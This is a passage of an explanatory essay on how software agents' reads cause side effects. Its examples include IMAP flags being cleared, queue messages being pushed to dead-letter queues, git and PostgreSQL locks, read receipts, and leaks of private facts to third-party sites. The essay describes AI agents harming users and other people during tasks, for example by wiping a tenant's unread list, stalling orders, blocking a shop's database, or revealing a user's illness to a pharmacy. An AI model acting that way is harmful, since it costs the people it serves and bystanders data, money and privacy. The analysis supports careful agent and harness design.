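# Side Effects of Reading: What Software Agents Change When They Look

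## What counts as a side effect of reading

Suppose a tenant asks an email assistant whether the landlord has written. The assistant doesn't know the landlord's name or address, so it opens all forty unread emails, finds nothing from the landlord and answers no. The answer is correct, but the emails are now marked as read, and the tenant had been using the unread marks to keep track of what still needed attention.

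The assistant is a software agent, a program that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions in other software. Today such programs are usually built on a language model. Agents handle mail, query company databases, browse the web and repair code, and much of that work is gathering information. An observation action is one that an agent takes to learn something, such as opening a message, running a query or listing the files in a folder. A side effect of a read is any change, cost or signal that an observation action causes beyond returning information. The vanished unread marks are a change, a provider's fee for a database query is a cost, and an alarm on a security team's screen is a signal.

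The first of these definitions classifies actions by their purpose, so it covers more than the usual classifications do. *TrajMark* (2026), a method for marking the recorded runs of coding agents so that an owner can later identify them, treats exploring folders, searching and reading files as read-only, but groups running a program's tests with editing code. An agent usually runs tests to find something out, so a test run is an observation action too. It can also do much more than return information, because it executes whatever code the tests contain.

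### The model and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. It can output a request to open a message, but other software has to open it. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, uses "harness" for the layer that calls the model, handles its requests and decides when to stop. A tool call is one such request from an agent to an outside program or service. In the tenant's case, the harness passes the model the question and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request to open the first message. The harness sends that request to the mail service and returns the message's text to the model, which picks the next step. This repeats until the model gives an answer.

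The terms "harness" and "scaffold" do not yet have settled meanings. Hugging Face wrote its glossary after one of its staff returned from a conference with several conflicting explanations of them, and some developers use "scaffold" only for the model's instructions and tool descriptions. The broad sense of "harness", which covers all the ordinary software around the model, suits the study of side effects better because a mail server reacts the same way whichever layer sent the request. It is also close to the United Nations University's definition, which lists enabling the model to produce effects outside itself as one of the harness's functions.

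### Why agents read so much

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its coding agent, divides a task into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. In the guide's example, the agent is asked to fix failing tests. It runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again, and only the edit is meant to change the code.

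In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) used a rule-based program to sort the actions in 143,209 recorded runs of coding agents. Across twelve configurations of recent Claude and GPT models that worked on the same 110 tasks, reading files made up 23 to 32 percent of actions and changing files 11 to 20 percent. The read figure excludes searches, folder listings and test runs. On a sample of 500 actions, the program agreed with a panel of six language models on the main type of action 82 percent of the time. That error is too small to worry about for a gap of this size, but it would matter for finer comparisons. The tasks ran in isolated test environments, where a read could disturb nobody, so the figures show how much the agents read but not whether reading causes harm.

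Agents look around so much mainly because they usually start out knowing nothing about the particular system they are working on. Database researchers at Berkeley call this missing knowledge grounding. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required combining data from two databases. They ran every task twice and labelled by hand what each step was for. An average run took 12.67 queries. About seven of them only explored which tables existed and what their columns held, and just over one attempted the whole task.

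The researchers then repeated the runs with hints in the prompt, such as which column held the relevant information. Total queries fell by 18 percent, to 10.38. Exploration fell slightly more, from 7.0 queries to about 5.5, but still made up over half of the total. Telling an agent where to look evidently reduces its exploration but leaves most of it in place, at least for a 2025 model on a small set of tasks.

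Two other things keep the number of reads high. Anthropic notes that each new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, so the agent has to explore the same system again unless it or its user saved what it learned. Agents also read more when they are set to work more carefully, which can trigger more side effects. Badertdinov and Golubev found that the average run of Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 31 actions at the lowest effort setting to 54 at the second-highest, and more than half of the added actions were exploring and reading. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its own changes after the last edit rose from 13 to 67 percent.

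### What the web means by a safe request

The best-known attempt to define a harmless read comes from HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other programs use to make requests to web servers. Many tool calls use it too. Every HTTP request names a method, such as GET to fetch a page, POST to submit something for processing or DELETE to remove a resource. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard, calls a method safe if its meaning is "essentially read-only", that is, if "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. Under the standard, reasonable use of a safe method should also not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server. GET is safe by this definition, as are the lesser-known HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE.

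The standard distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones so that automatic programs, such as the crawlers that build search indexes, can follow links without fear of doing damage. Software agents are in much the same position. However, the standard also says that a server may respond to a safe request with behaviour that is not read-only, or even with behaviour that is harmful. Most servers log every request, and Fielding and colleagues still call the request safe although the log might fill the disk and bring the server down. Following an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account, and that request is safe as well. These requests count as safe because the client did not ask for the extra behaviour and so cannot be held accountable for it.

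HTTP's definition of a safe request has long been about responsibility. Holtman (1998), in *The Safe Response Header Field*, read the HTTP standard of the time as using "unsafe" for a request that "causes side effects for which the user will be held accountable". Rose (2017), writing to the group that maintains HTTP, observed that only the client judges whether a request is safe, presumably because the client cannot know what the server does. The definition therefore covers what the client asked for but not what happens as a result.

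That is sensible for a person with a browser, since nobody could click on a link if they were to blame for every hidden consequence. But an agent deciding whether to open a message needs to predict what will follow, because the tenant's list is gone whoever is to blame. Masinter (2002), recalling earlier discussions in the HTTP working group, reported a view that the server, not the request method, ultimately determined whether a request was safe. He also recalled that most of the uses then under discussion needed this information only after the request. An agent needs it beforehand, and the server has no duty to provide it then.

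The phrase "reasonable use" leaves another gap in the definition, because Fielding and colleagues attach no number to it. Liu and colleagues point out that a single agent could in theory issue hundreds or thousands of requests a second. If a program did this using only GET requests, every request would count as safe, yet the program would place on the server the kind of burden that the definition assumes safe requests don't cause.

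Newer standards have not closed the gap. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) added a method for queries too long to fit in a web address. Programs had been sending these by POST, so an observer could not tell a search from a submission. QUERY is defined as safe, and clients may repeat it automatically after a failure. But the specification also lets the server create additional resources in response, such as a stored copy of the results at its own address. An agent that sends ten thousand QUERY requests could therefore leave behind ten thousand stored results, even though each request counts as safe.

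### Permission, label and effect

Discussions of "read-only" agents tend to merge three claims that can each be true without the others.

An agent may have permission only to read, meaning that an administrator grants certain rights to an account or a mode of operation and the system refuses everything else. This limit is useful but doesn't prevent every side effect. A database account that cannot alter a row can still run a query that occupies the machine for an hour. Claude Code has a plan mode in which, as Anthropic describes it, the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing the user's source files. That description doesn't mention the log of a remote service or the bill for a query. Anthropic also explains that Claude Code can undo its file edits but can't reverse actions that affect remote databases and other outside systems in the same way.

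A read-only label is weaker, since it is a declaration by whoever built a tool or interface that the tool does not modify its environment. The GET method is one such label, and the protocols that connect agents to tools now carry labels too. Fielding and colleagues describe web addresses that contain an instruction such as "do=delete", so that fetching the address deletes something. They require the page's owner to disable the action when a safe request arrives, and warn of unfortunate results if the owner doesn't and an automatic program visits every link. *Safe interactions*, from W3C, the consortium that develops web standards, likewise calls it wrong to publish a link that subscribes people to a mailing list or charges their credit card when they follow it. Both texts make the publisher responsible, so an agent that trusts a label is trusting a stranger to have met that responsibility.

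People usually want to know that a read has no effects. Access rights and declarations can't establish this, because it depends on what the system does. Someone has to compare the system's state before and after the read, and even a complete comparison would miss a charge to an account held elsewhere or an email to a security officer. A request that isn't declared safe may also have no effects, such as a search sent by POST.

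### Reads that the model did not choose

A harness also makes reads that the model doesn't choose, because its developers programmed it to. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a Claude Code session begins, the harness loads the code repository's current branch, status and recent history into the model's instructions, along with a file of standing project instructions. During the session, it adds a note when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, then re-reads up to five of the files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the ones Anthropic describes as most recently modified. It also re-reads the project instructions from disk.

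On a programmer's own laptop, these reads have almost no consequences. They matter more if the harness is connected to a mailbox or a metered database. An assistant whose harness fetched the ten latest emails at the start of every session could clear their unread marks before the tenant typed anything. Telling the model "don't open anything unless I ask" would not prevent this, because the model doesn't decide to fetch the emails. Only a change to the harness or its settings would help. The usual way of counting reads also misses those run by the harness. Badertdinov and Golubev analyzed individual tool calls, and a file that the harness loads by itself is not a tool call, so their figures understate how much an agent as a whole reads.

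### Who pays for a look

Reading most obviously affects the user, who may lose unread marks or be billed for queries. The user also gets the answer, though, and may think the exchange fair. It is less favourable for everyone else affected.

Operators, the people who run the system that the agent reads, supply the computing and storage, and much of this can be wasted. Liu and colleagues had a small model attempt each problem in a standard set of database questions fifty times, and found that often less than 10 to 20 percent of the total work was distinct. People would still have reason to run agents this way, because success rates in the same study rose by between 14 and 70 percent as the number of attempts grew.

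An agent's reading may slow a system for its other users. Giurgiu and Nidd (2025) argue in *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* that agents which do not know a database's layout send many tiny exploratory queries, and that hundreds of these at once would compete for locks on the database's own catalogue of tables. Locks are temporary claims on data that make other programs wait or fail. Giurgiu and Nidd base this argument on how databases work, not on measurements. The HTTP rule of accountability divides responsibility between the client and the server, so it leaves out a colleague whose report is delayed. It also leaves out outsiders, such as an advertiser who pays for a click by a program that will never buy anything.

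A read can also impair the agent's later steps, because whatever it returns takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of PostgreSQL, a common database system that has hundreds of internal tables before anyone stores anything in it. A request to list the tables and their details can return thousands of rows, nearly all useless to the agent. Anthropic warns that when Claude Code summarises a full context, detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the tenant had begun by asking the assistant to leave the solicitor's letters alone, opening forty emails could have pushed that request out of the context window.

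## Reads that change the data or what people are told

The way the assistant fetched the mail cleared the tenant's unread marks. It could have fetched the same text without clearing them.

### How opening an email marks it as read

Many mail programs fetch messages from a server using IMAP, a protocol maintained by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Under the IETF's *Internet Message Access Protocol (IMAP)*, the server keeps a list of flags with each message. The flag `\Seen` marks a message as read, and `\Flagged` marks it for urgent or special attention. Because the server holds the flags, a lasting change made through one program also appears on the user's phone and laptop.

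To read a message over IMAP, a program sends a FETCH command that names the parts it needs. If it requests `BODY[]`, the server returns the whole message and marks it as read by setting the `\Seen` flag. If it requests `BODY.PEEK[]`, the server returns the same text and leaves the flag alone. Using the BODY form to request only the date and sender still marks the message as read, so an assistant that checked the senders of forty unread emails this way would mark all forty as read. The ENVELOPE item returns the date, sender and subject without affecting the flag.

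A program can also protect the whole mailbox at once by opening it with EXAMINE instead of SELECT. It must use one of these commands before it can fetch anything. Both return the same information, but EXAMINE opens the mailbox read-only, and the server must then refuse any lasting change. This is more reliable for an agent than BODY.PEEK because it covers every later request the model makes, while BODY.PEEK has to be used in each one.

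EXAMINE is also stricter than read-only permission. If an account has read-only access to a shared mailbox, SELECT opens the mailbox as read-only too, but the IETF lets some servers keep changing that user's own marks, such as which messages the user has seen. Read-only access therefore may not stop an agent from changing those marks.

Setting `\Seen` also affects later searches for unread mail. The IETF's example of two commands that a server must not reorder is a fetch that marks messages as read and a search for unread messages, because the search results depend on which runs first. An agent that opens all the unread mail, loses its place and searches for unread mail again will get an empty list.

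The server should report any flags that a fetch has changed, so a well-built harness could note which messages were affected and remove `\Seen` from them afterwards with a STORE command. But if the tenant had opened one of the emails on a phone in the meantime, the harness would wrongly mark it as unread again.

In Gmail's programming interface, by contrast, UNREAD is a label on the message, like INBOX or STARRED, and a program adds or removes labels with a separate request. A program that only fetches messages should therefore leave the label in place. Google also offers a permission that only allows viewing messages and settings, and a program needs a broader one to change mail.

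An agent may not need the full text. Google runs a Gmail server that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the server's search tool returns the sender, subject and a short snippet of each message, and the agent has to call another tool to get the body. The tenant's assistant could have searched for "rent" or "lease", read the snippets and opened two or three likely messages.

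These precautions don't help an agent that works through the screen, such as one that operates a web browser by looking at the page and clicking on things as a person would. To read an email, such an agent clicks on the subject line, and the page's code usually responds as it would to the owner's click, by sending a request to mark the message as read. So the same model, given the same account and the same question, can leave messages unread when it uses the programming interface and mark them as read when it uses the browser.

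### What is lost with the unread mark

The `\Seen` flag records that someone opened a message, but people like the tenant treat unread messages as ones they haven't dealt with yet. This works only while the owner is the mailbox's sole reader. Once the assistant has opened the forty emails, they are marked the same way as the ones the tenant has read and finished with. The flag has no history, so it can't be used to separate them again.

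All the emails are still there, and the tenant can search for any they remember. But people keep a list to remind them of things they would otherwise forget. If one of the forty emails was a reminder to renew an insurance policy, the tenant will probably not find out until the policy has lapsed.

Some people would lose nothing if an agent marked their email as read. Blake Barnes of Google told Fortune (2026) that many Gmail users feel pressure as their unread count rises, and that some are embarrassed by it, such as a person with 4,000 unread emails. That person is unlikely to be using unread messages as a to-do list and might be pleased to see the count fall. An agent can't see the owner's habits directly in the mailbox, but it can make a guess from the number of unread messages. Twelve unread messages in an otherwise read mailbox were probably left that way on purpose.

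IMAP's `\Flagged` flag is a better way to mark messages that need attention. Many mail programs show it as a star or a small flag, and fetching a message never sets or clears it. Someone who stars the messages that need attention can let an agent read everything else, but few people will think to start doing this before they first use an assistant.

Other software also relies on the unread mark. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* suggests telling its agent to go through the unread emails every morning at seven, summarise them, create tasks for anything that needs following up and archive the unimportant ones. If a second assistant opened the night's mail at ten to seven, Google's agent would find nothing unread, and the user would get an empty summary and assume that nobody had written.

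### Reads that use something up

Any number of programs can read the same email, but some systems give each item to only one reader, so reading an item there keeps others from getting it.

A message queue is a common example. One program puts jobs in the queue as messages, and other programs, called workers, collect and carry them out. In Amazon's queue service, SQS, a message stays in the queue after a worker receives it, but SQS hides it from the other workers so that two of them don't do the same job. The message stays hidden for 30 seconds by default, according to the AWS documentation (*Amazon SQS visibility timeout*). The worker deletes the message when it finishes the job. If it doesn't do so in time, the message becomes visible again and another worker can collect it.

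SQS also counts how often it has handed out each message. An operator can set a maximum, and AWS's *Using dead-letter queues in Amazon SQS* explains that a message which reaches it without being deleted goes to a dead-letter queue, a holding place for jobs that nobody managed to complete. The default maximum is ten, according to AWS's *Why are my Amazon SQS messages unexpectedly sent to a DLQ?*

Suppose an online shop puts every order into such a queue, and the workers that should pass the orders to the warehouse have stopped. The owner asks an agent to find out why nothing is being shipped. To read an order's contents, the agent receives it from the queue without deleting it, then checks again every thirty seconds for changes. It gets the same order each time, and receives it for the tenth time at 270 seconds. The order becomes visible again at 300 seconds, and the next attempt to receive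 it sends it to the dead-letter queue. Even after the workers are repaired, that order won't be shipped until someone notices it and moves it back, because the workers collect from the main queue.

If the workers had been healthy, one of them would probably have picked up the order as soon as it reappeared, and the agent's look would have delayed it by half a minute. The damage is worst when the workers have failed, which is also when an owner is most likely to send an agent to investigate. Workers that crash halfway through a job also use up receipts, so a single look can be enough to send an order that has already failed nine times to the dead-letter queue. People can cause the same problem. AWS lists viewing messages in its web console as one reason messages turn up unexpectedly in a dead-letter queue.

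Two settings can make looking at a message do more harm. In a first-in-first-out queue, SQS delivers messages of the same group strictly in order, so while one is hidden, the later ones in its group have to wait. If the shop groups its orders by customer, looking at a customer's first order holds up that customer's later orders. The second setting is how long each queue keeps its messages. In a standard queue, a message keeps its original date when SQS moves it to a dead-letter queue. An order that is three days old when it reaches a dead-letter queue with a four-day limit will be deleted a day later, even if the main queue would have kept it for two weeks.

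The agent can hand a message back immediately by setting its hiding time to zero, but the receipt still counts towards the maximum. The agent did not need to receive any messages in this case, because Amazon's monitoring service reports how many messages workers are holding and how old the oldest message is. An old message and no activity would have shown that the workers had stopped.

Some links also work only once. A password-reset email contains a web address with a long random code, which the website accepts only once so that nobody who finds the email later can use it. Some sites use up the code as soon as any program fetches the address. On those sites, if an agent follows the link to see what the email is about, the user gets an error when they click it later. With a one-time sign-in link, the agent's browser may be logged in instead of the user's. Services for sharing passwords and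 other secrets often delete the text after it is first viewed. The agent's context window may then hold the only copy, which could be lost when the harness next summarizes the context.

### Two histories of links that acted when software fetched them

Websites can guard against this by having the link open a page with a button, and using up the code only when the person presses it. Web developers learned to do this partly because programs fetched links nobody had clicked.

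In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that users installed in their browsers. It fetched the pages linked from whatever page the user was viewing, so that they would appear faster after a click. Jason Fried (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, reported that a few customers of Backpack, a web application from his company, 37signals, had complained that their pages were disappearing. The company traced this to the accelerator, which was requesting every link on a page, including those that read "delete this". Many developers protected such links with a script that displayed "Are you sure?" when the user clicked, but the accelerator requested the link's address directly, so the script never ran.

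Readers added their own cases in the comments on Fried's post. One blamed the accelerator for deleting important sales leads from a company database. Another couldn't stay logged in to webmail because the program kept following the sign-out link. These reports are anecdotal, and not everyone could reproduce the problem. One reader found that the accelerator fetched only the links that pages explicitly marked for early loading. Another suspected that it was showing people stored copies of each other's pages, so that one person's real click deleted another person's data. Fried's company could judge better than most of the commenters because it could see its own server's traffic.

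People then argued about who was at fault. The HTTP standard of the time said that a GET request "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve, and several readers argued that 37signals had broken the rule. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the IETF defines "SHOULD NOT" as discouraging a practice without banning it. David Heinemeier Hansson, a programmer at 37signals, explained in the comments why so many developers had felt free to ignore the advice. Search engines' crawlers couldn't get past a password, so only people had ever followed the delete links inside a private account. The accelerator ran in the user's browser, so it could reach any link the user could see. Software agents that work in a logged-in browser can do the same.

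Fried's remedy was to refuse any request that the accelerator had labelled as an early load, which worked only while the accelerator labelled its requests. In October, a poster called inforequest (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, warned WordPress developers that the new version no longer did so. Bicking, a programmer who thought it unrealistic to expect everyone to repair old applications, noticed that this version seemed to skip addresses containing a question mark. Many sites put instructions such as "delete" after the question mark, so skipping those addresses would have prevented many accidents, though not on sites whose delete links had no question mark.

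A second case involves mailing lists, whose emails can carry a hidden line, the List-Unsubscribe header, with a web address that removes the recipient from the list. According to *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017), anti-spam software often fetched every address in a message's headers to check whether the message was dangerous, and so unsubscribed people who had never asked to leave. The list's owner had no automatic way to tell a scanner's request from a person's.

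Senders responded by making the unsubscribe link lead to a confirmation page, which a person would act on and a scanner would not. This stopped accidental unsubscribes but made leaving harder, and people who find it hard to leave tend to report the mail as junk, which makes the sender's mail less likely to reach other people's inboxes. A confirmation page also doesn't work when a mail service tries to unsubscribe someone in the background, for example after the user has reported a message as junk and agreed to be taken off the list.

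Levine and Herkula's standard solved this by separating fetching from unsubscribing. The sender adds a second header containing the words "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click". To unsubscribe a user, the mail service sends those words to the address in a POST request, and the sender removes the user without further questions. A GET request to the same address can still bring up the confirmation page. The mail service must have the user's consent before sending the POST, but the standard doesn't specify how to obtain it. Scanners can still fetch every address they find without unsubscribing anybody.

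The confirmation page and the "Are you sure?" script both rely on automatic programs being unable to respond to them. That was a fair assumption in 2005 and in 2017. But an agent built on a language model can read a confirmation page and press the button, and an agent working in a real browser will see the script's question and can click OK. An agent trying to find out where a link leads may well press the button, since the page presents it as the way to continue. Separating GET from POST is a more reliable safeguard, provided that the harness lets the agent fetch pages freely and makes it ask the user before submitting anything.

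### Reads that reset a "last used" record

Many systems record when an item was last read, and a read by an agent counts like any other. File systems, for example, keep an access time for each file. On most Linux machines, reading a file updates its access time if that time is more than a day old or earlier than the file's last change. An agent that searches the text of ten thousand old files can therefore make them all look recently used.

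Some clean-up programs delete temporary files that nobody has read for a set number of days, so after the agent's search they will keep files they would have removed. An investigator who wants to know when an employee last opened a document will find the time of the agent's search instead. The effect is most awkward when the agent's task is to find unused files, because opening each one to judge whether it still matters destroys the evidence for the next review. The agent can answer the question by listing the files with their dates, which leaves their access times unchanged.

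Amazon's file storage service, S3, uses the same kind of record to set prices in its Intelligent-Tiering storage class. A file that nobody has read for 30 days moves to a cheaper tier, and after 90 days to an even cheaper one. Reading the file moves it back to the most expensive tier, where it stays until another 30 days pass without a read. An agent asked to summarise a company's archive would move every file it opened, and the company would pay more to store them for months. Listing files or checking their size and date doesn't count as reading.

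### Reads that tell other people something

Besides changing data, a read can change what other people believe, often without changing any record the user can see.

Email senders can request a read receipt, an automatic reply confirming that the recipient has opened the message. The recipient's mail program sends it, usually after asking, and IMAP has a mark to record that the receipt was sent. A harness that fetches messages straight from the server sends no receipt unless its developers built that in. An agent that operates a mail program on screen may be asked whether to send a receipt and click yes to get to the message. Many chat services show the sender that a message has been read as soon as someone opens the conversation, without asking.

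Senders can track whether an email is opened by including an image, often invisible, with a URL unique to each recipient. When the mail program displays the email and loads the image, the sender's server records the request. This tells the sender that the email address is in use and roughly when someone opened the email. Levine and Herkula mention this as a simpler way to test an address than any their own standard makes possible. An agent that opens the message in a browser generally loads the image, unless the mail service blocks images or loads them on the recipient's behalf, but an agent that reads only the text does not.

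LinkedIn can tell members who has viewed their profile. If a recruiter's agent opens two hundred profiles to draw up a shortlist of five, all two hundred people may see the recruiter's name, including colleagues of the five.

An agent can reveal a private fact about its user even on a site that sends no notices. *AgentTell* (2026) describes how this can happen when an agent uses two sites in one session. The agent learns the fact on the first site. The second site's operator has prepared a page with one action for each fact that might be true, along with general actions that would complete the task just as well. For example, an agent might book a diabetes appointment and then go to a pharmacy's site to buy plasters. The pharmacy's page has a general search box and a link for each of several illnesses. If the agent clicks the diabetes link, the pharmacy learns something the user never told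 it. The design includes a reference condition in which the agent has not learned the fact, so a researcher can tell whether a click reflects the fact or only the page's layout.

Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call this an epistemic side effect, meaning a change that actions cause in what people or other agents know or believe and that the objective did not explicitly call for. They distinguish false beliefs, ignorance, and true beliefs that turn out to be harmful. Their examples of the last kind include private facts that reach the wrong person, such as plans for a surprise party.

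Reading can produce all three. A profile-view notice is true and may be unwelcome. A read receipt can lead the landlord to believe falsely that the tenant has read a letter that only the assistant has opened. Gruber (2005) complained that Google's accelerator would similarly distort publishers' visitor statistics by requesting pages that no one went on to read. The unread marks are a less obvious case. The tenant believed that every email without a mark had been dealt with, and this was true until the assistant ran. Klassen and colleagues allow for this because they require knowledge to be true, so a person can lose knowledge when the world changes and their belief does not.

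They also tried to train a program to avoid such effects. In a simulated kitchen, a robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person comes in to do a task of their own. The person can't see into closed cupboards and hasn't watched the robot. Ordinarily the robot earns a reward r at each step, and here every step costs it one point, so it looks for the shortest route. Klassen and colleagues changed the reward for its last step to

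r′ = α₁·r + γ·α₂·E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the state of the kitchen when the robot leaves, h is what the person has observed, and V(h, s) is how well the person can be expected to do from then on. E averages over the different things the person might want, γ is a discount for later rewards, and α₁ and α₂ weight the robot's interests and the person's. Including h makes the robot account for what the person will believe, as well as for where things are.

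The unmodified robot put all the utensils and dishes into one cupboard because that was quicker. A person who looked for the dishes in their old place lost seven points, and one who checked only one cupboard never finished. With the new reward, the robot gave up four points to put everything back where it had found it. It also walked around a "wet floor" sign that it would otherwise have knocked over, and closed a cupboard containing spoiled food that the person would otherwise have eaten. A version that assumed the person could see everything failed in both of those cases, because such a person would not need the sign and would recognise the food as spoiled.

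The researchers tested five small scenarios and wrote the possible human behaviours by hand. They point out that their method cannot directly penalise a false belief and responds only if the belief makes the person do worse. A mail agent would know much less than the robot. To work out how clearing the marks would affect the tenant, it would have to know that the tenant uses them as a list. To judge the effect of a read receipt, it would have to know what the landlord will do on learning that the message was read.

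## Reads that lock, wake or overload a system

A read can interfere with other work even when it changes no records and no one's beliefs. Answering a request takes time and capacity, and some systems also lock data while they answer. For coding agents, the most common case is a command that many programmers run dozens of times a day and consider harmless.

### How `git status` makes a commit fail

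Most software teams use Git to record versions of their code. Agents run its `status` command to see which files have changed since the last recorded version. A harness may run it too, as Claude Code's does when a session begins.

Git keeps an index, a file that records the date, size and other details of each file as git last saw them. According to git's documentation, a command compares these details with the current ones before it reads any contents. If the details have changed, `git status` may have to read the file and recompute its fingerprint, a short code derived from the contents. It then writes the new details into the index so that the next command can skip that work. The manual page, *git-status(1)*, describes this write as an optimisation that isn't needed to produce the answer.

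Before writing to the index, git creates a lock file named `index.lock`. While that file exists, no other git command can update the index. Adding a file or making a commit requires an update, so if a programmer runs `git commit` while a background `git status` holds the lock, the commit fails with an error that git cannot create `index.lock` because the file exists. Retrying usually works.

If `git status` finds the lock taken, it skips its write, and the only loss is the work that write would have saved. A commit in the same position fails, because the lock file doesn't show that its holder's write was optional. King (2017), in *[PATCH] git* considered letting other commands signal that they wanted the lock, but this would have been complicated and error-prone. Background programs could have switched to git's lower-level commands, but those report less and rely on the index on disk having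 already been refreshed. King chose instead to add an option, `--no-optional-locks`, which makes git skip any locking that the requested command can do without. Johannes Schindelin had written a similar option for the Windows version a year before, and the developers of GitHub Desktop, a graphical program for git, had complained that it existed nowhere else.

With this option, the refreshed details are lost when the command exits, so a background program may repeatedly recompute the fingerprint of the same edited file until the user runs a command that saves it. This hardly matters for a small project.

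King also made the setting available as an environment variable, `GIT_OPTIONAL_LOCKS=0`, which a program passes on to any program it starts. This is the most useful part of the design for agents, because a harness can set the variable once to cover every git command the model runs, including those inside scripts. King considered naming the option `--read-only` but decided against it because the option avoids only the writes that might obstruct someone else.

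Some tools still leave the variable unset. Storybook, a tool for building web page components, can watch a project for changes, and it ran five git commands in parallel after each edit. This made users' own `git add` and `git commit` commands fail intermittently. *Change-Detection* (valentinpalkovic, 2026) fixed this by setting the variable to 0, more than eight years after King proposed it.

### Locks that stay behind

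Locks that last a few milliseconds are a nuisance, but users of coding agents have also reported locks that lasted for minutes or until they restarted the program. In *Language_server_macos_arm holds .git/index.lock indefinitely, blocking git operations*, a user of Google's Antigravity, a code editor with built-in agents, traced one such lock to the editor's language server, a background program that analyses code. The server had held an empty lock file for at least thirteen minutes. The user cleared the lock by deleting the file by hand.

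A user of Cursor, another such editor, reported much the same problem in *Git Lock File Issue in Cursor (Mac)*. The user's agents ran no git commands that write, only the occasional `git log`, yet `git add` typed in a separate terminal sometimes failed, and then kept failing until the user closed Cursor. Cursor's staff acknowledged reports on both Windows and macOS and said that an earlier fix evidently hadn't been enough. They suspected the sandbox in which Cursor runs commands automatically. Neither thread settles the cause, so they are evidence that the failures happen when agents are in use, but not that `git status` causes them.

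In the report *Agent Shell Commands Timeout on Git Operations, Leaving Stale Lock Files*, a Cursor agent's `git status` ran past the time limit and the harness shut down the shell. The next attempt, with a longer limit, failed because `index.lock` already existed. The harness had probably ended git while it held the lock. Git normally deletes its lock file when it exits, but it can't if the operating system kills it outright. This is more likely in large projects, where `git status` can be very slow when it has to search every folder for untracked files. Git's manual suggests several settings that shorten the search, and the fastest is to leave untracked files out of the output.

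An agent that finds a git lock file will probably find the same advice its user would and delete the file. That is right if the lock is stale, but if another git command is still writing, deleting the lock lets two programs change the index at once and can damage it. The agent can run one harmless command first to check whether any git process is still running.

In 2026 a Claude Code user on macOS reported that the TypeScript compiler, left in watch mode to recompile the project whenever a file changed, was recompiling about every 20 seconds although nobody had touched the code. This happened while Claude Code was open and some edited files had not yet been added to git. The user blamed the `git status` and `git log` commands that Claude Code runs periodically for its status bar, and argued that git's checks on the edited files made macOS announce a change. Part of the user's diagnosis is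 doubtful, since reading a file's date and size doesn't normally count as a change, whereas creating a lock file and rewriting git's index do. Running the same checks with optional locks turned off would help show whether the lock file and index writes were the cause.

### A slow query and the queue behind it

Databases also lock data, although good ones are designed to keep reads from blocking other work. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, SELECT, the command that reads rows, takes the weakest of eight table locks, ACCESS SHARE. While one program holds this lock, others can still read the table and add, change or delete rows. ACCESS SHARE conflicts only with the strongest lock, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, which many changes to a table's structure require, such as adding a column.

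A long read delays a structural change, and later lock requests queue behind that change. In a mailing-list exchange, an administrator asked why ordinary reads were stuck when the only thing ahead of them was a structural change that hadn't yet started. Albe (2024), in *Re: cascading lock issue*, confirmed that the waiting change blocks everything behind it. New reads are compatible with the running read but conflict with the waiting change.

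Suppose the online shop whose orders had stopped shipping keeps its orders in a PostgreSQL table, and the owner asks an agent which customers buy most often. The agent writes a query that takes ten minutes. The shop's website reads the orders table twenty times a second, using a separate connection each time. The server allows 100 connections, PostgreSQL's usual default.

| Time | In the database | On the website |
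|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The agent's query starts and takes an ACCESS SHARE lock | No effect |
| 9:02:00 | A colleague's software update asks to add a column and waits for the agent's query | No effect yet |
| 9:02:01 | Each new read of the orders table queues behind the update | Order pages hang |
| 9:02:05 | About 100 connections are waiting, and the server refuses more | Pages that have nothing to do with orders fail as well |
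| 9:10:00 | The agent's query ends, the update takes a few milliseconds, and the waiting reads run | The site recovers |

The shop loses eight minutes of business. Nobody would have noticed the agent's query or the colleague's update if either had run alone, so a test that runs only the agent against a copy of the database would find nothing wrong. The colleague would get most of the blame, because the outage began when the update started.

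A lock lasts until the end of the transaction, the unit of work that a program opens and later closes, even if the query finishes sooner. Many programming libraries open a transaction with the first query and leave it open until the program closes it. An agent's harness built on such a library could read one row in a millisecond and then hold its lock while the model composes the next step or the user is away. *all your gucs in a row idle in transaction session timeout*, a post on a blog about running PostgreSQL, describes this as a classic outage that its author had diagnosed more than once, in which the site is down and the list of running queries is almost empty.

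PostgreSQL can close a transaction that sits idle too long, but this limit is off by default, and Amazon's managed version sets it to 24 hours. The timer restarts with each query, so an agent that sends one every four minutes will never reach a five-minute limit, however long its transaction stays open. Since version 17, PostgreSQL has had a separate limit on a transaction's total length. PostgreSQL's documentation advises against holding transactions open while waiting for a person's input, which is relevant to agents because their harnesses spend a lot of time waiting.

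A SELECT with FOR UPDATE also locks the rows it returns, so nobody else can change them until the transaction ends, and it writes to disk to mark them. Application code often uses this form when it is about to edit a row. An agent that copies such a query from the code to see its results will lock the returned rows too.

### A query that outlived its owner

In February 2024, deployments at Render, a company that hosts other companies' software, stopped working for hours. In *PostgreSQL Stories*, Fritz (2024) describes the search for the cause. Five attempts to update the test environment had hung at the same step, and Render runs every change there before releasing it to customers. The oldest open transaction was more than four hours old.

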